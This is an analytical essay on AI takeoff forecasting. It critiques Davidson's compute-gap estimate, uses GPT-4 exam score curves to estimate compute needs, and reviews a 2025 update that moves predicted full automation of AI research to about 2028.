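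The compute gap between weak and strong performance on one task could be larger or smaller than the gap between economically useful tasks. In Go, only the very best players can make a living, so the range from beginner to champion includes a long stretch with no economic value and could easily exceed the gap between useful tasks. But models might go from a weak lawyer's level to an excellent one's with 2 OOMs more compute while laboratory research remained 8 OOMs away. The MMLU gap could likewise be too large, because nobody pays for answers at the crowdworkers' level, or too small, because the exam includes no task that takes a professional a week.

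Comparisons with animals have a related weakness. If primate brains kept growing, we would expect them to surpass people at most tasks at around the same brain size, because they are built much like ours. AI is built differently, so it will probably surpass people in some fields long before others.

The reviewer also criticises how Davidson combines his evidence. Differences in brain size suggest that the gap is at least 2 OOMs, and the difference in compute between easy and hard language tasks suggests that it is at least 4. If both lower bounds are correct, the gap is at least 4 OOMs, and averaging them would give too low a bound.

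The compute gap could be much larger. The reviewer notes that learning by trial and error, as game-playing systems do, may need over 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute than learning from text, and that this could add to the 4 OOMs between easy and hard language tasks. If both kinds of task matter economically, the total is more than 8 OOMs, or nearly seven years at 1.2 OOMs a year.

This objection refutes the premise that the exam gap carries over to general ability, but it doesn't show that takeoff will be slow. The reviewer thinks takeoff could well be faster and sooner than in Davidson's model, because a new technique might suddenly give language models the abilities they lack. The reviewer expects a slower takeoff, however, if progress follows the model.

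### What exam curves can still measure

The best reply is that exams show how steeply ability rises with compute, even if they don't show how far AI has to go. Redwood Research's estimate of about one standard deviation (SD) per OOM of compute, discussed earlier, is one such slope. If we know how far AI is behind people on a task, we can use the slope to estimate roughly how much compute it needs to catch up.

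On the Gaokao physics questions in AGIEval, average test-takers scored 71% and the top 1% scored 94%. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% begins 2.3 standard deviations (SDs) above the average, so one SD is about 10 points. GPT-4 scored 46%, or 2.5 SDs below the average. On AGIEval's SAT mathematics questions, it scored higher than the top 1%, so it was at least 2.3 SDs above the average. GPT-4's results on the two exams are therefore about 4.8 SDs or more apart.

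If each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds one standard deviation (SD) to exam performance, GPT-4 would have needed about 2.5 OOMs more to match the average physics candidate, and 4.8 to do as well in physics as it did in SAT mathematics. With Greenblatt's range of 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, the larger figure becomes 4 to 6 OOMs. This figure estimates the distance between an easy task and a hard one, which the reviewer asked for and the exam gap doesn't measure.

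The method assumes the same slope for both subjects, although the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied widely from exam to exam. It also fails where models still score near chance, because the slope can't be estimated from their scores. And it needs human as well as AI scores on the task, but human scores hardly exist for work that takes weeks. Exam curves could therefore help to estimate Davidson's gap only if researchers had comparable results for a wide range of economically important tasks.

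Greenblatt suggests a more relevant measurement, timing how long AI takes to go from matching a median employee at an AI company to matching the best few researchers. In his example, this takes two years at the ordinary pace of progress. If full automation then produced five ordinary years of progress in the next year, AI would advance by another two and a half times that gap. These figures are hypothetical, but the method would measure actual research ability. However, AI would have closed most of the gap before anyone could complete the measurement.

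### The 2025 update of the model

A 2025 update of Davidson's model keeps his gap but revises the starting point and the growth rate of effective compute. In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Epoch AI's later figures imply about 12 times a year, or 1.1 OOMs. At a constant rate, that cuts the time to cross 4 OOMs from ten years to 3.7. Under conservative assumptions about the new trends, the faster growth alone moves the model's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

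The update's other change is to assume that the leading models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. METR's tests provide some support, because the best models then did about as well as human researchers on research engineering tasks when both had roughly four hours. But the step from those tests to 2.5% is a judgement, and the update treats anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable.

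Davidson put the distance from automating 1% of tasks to automating 100% at 6 OOMs. If models trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP could already automate 2.5%, full automation would need about 2 × 10^32, almost 4 OOMs less than his original 10^36. Automating 20% would need 4 OOMs less than full automation, or about 2 × 10^28. This is 1.3 OOMs above the models of late 2024, or a little over a year of growth at the newer rate.

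Together, the two changes move full automation to late 2028. The update also includes an aggressive case (2026) and a conservative case (2035), with an average of about 2030. The aggressive case looks wrong, since less than three months of 2026 remain. In the central case, AI would be able to automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026.

The update makes a stronger case for rapid growth in effective compute, but it has no new evidence about how much is needed to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, and still uses Davidson's estimate of 4 orders of magnitude. If the reviewer is right that the true figure is more than 8, growth at the newer rate would take over seven years to get there, unless AI's help with research shortened the time.
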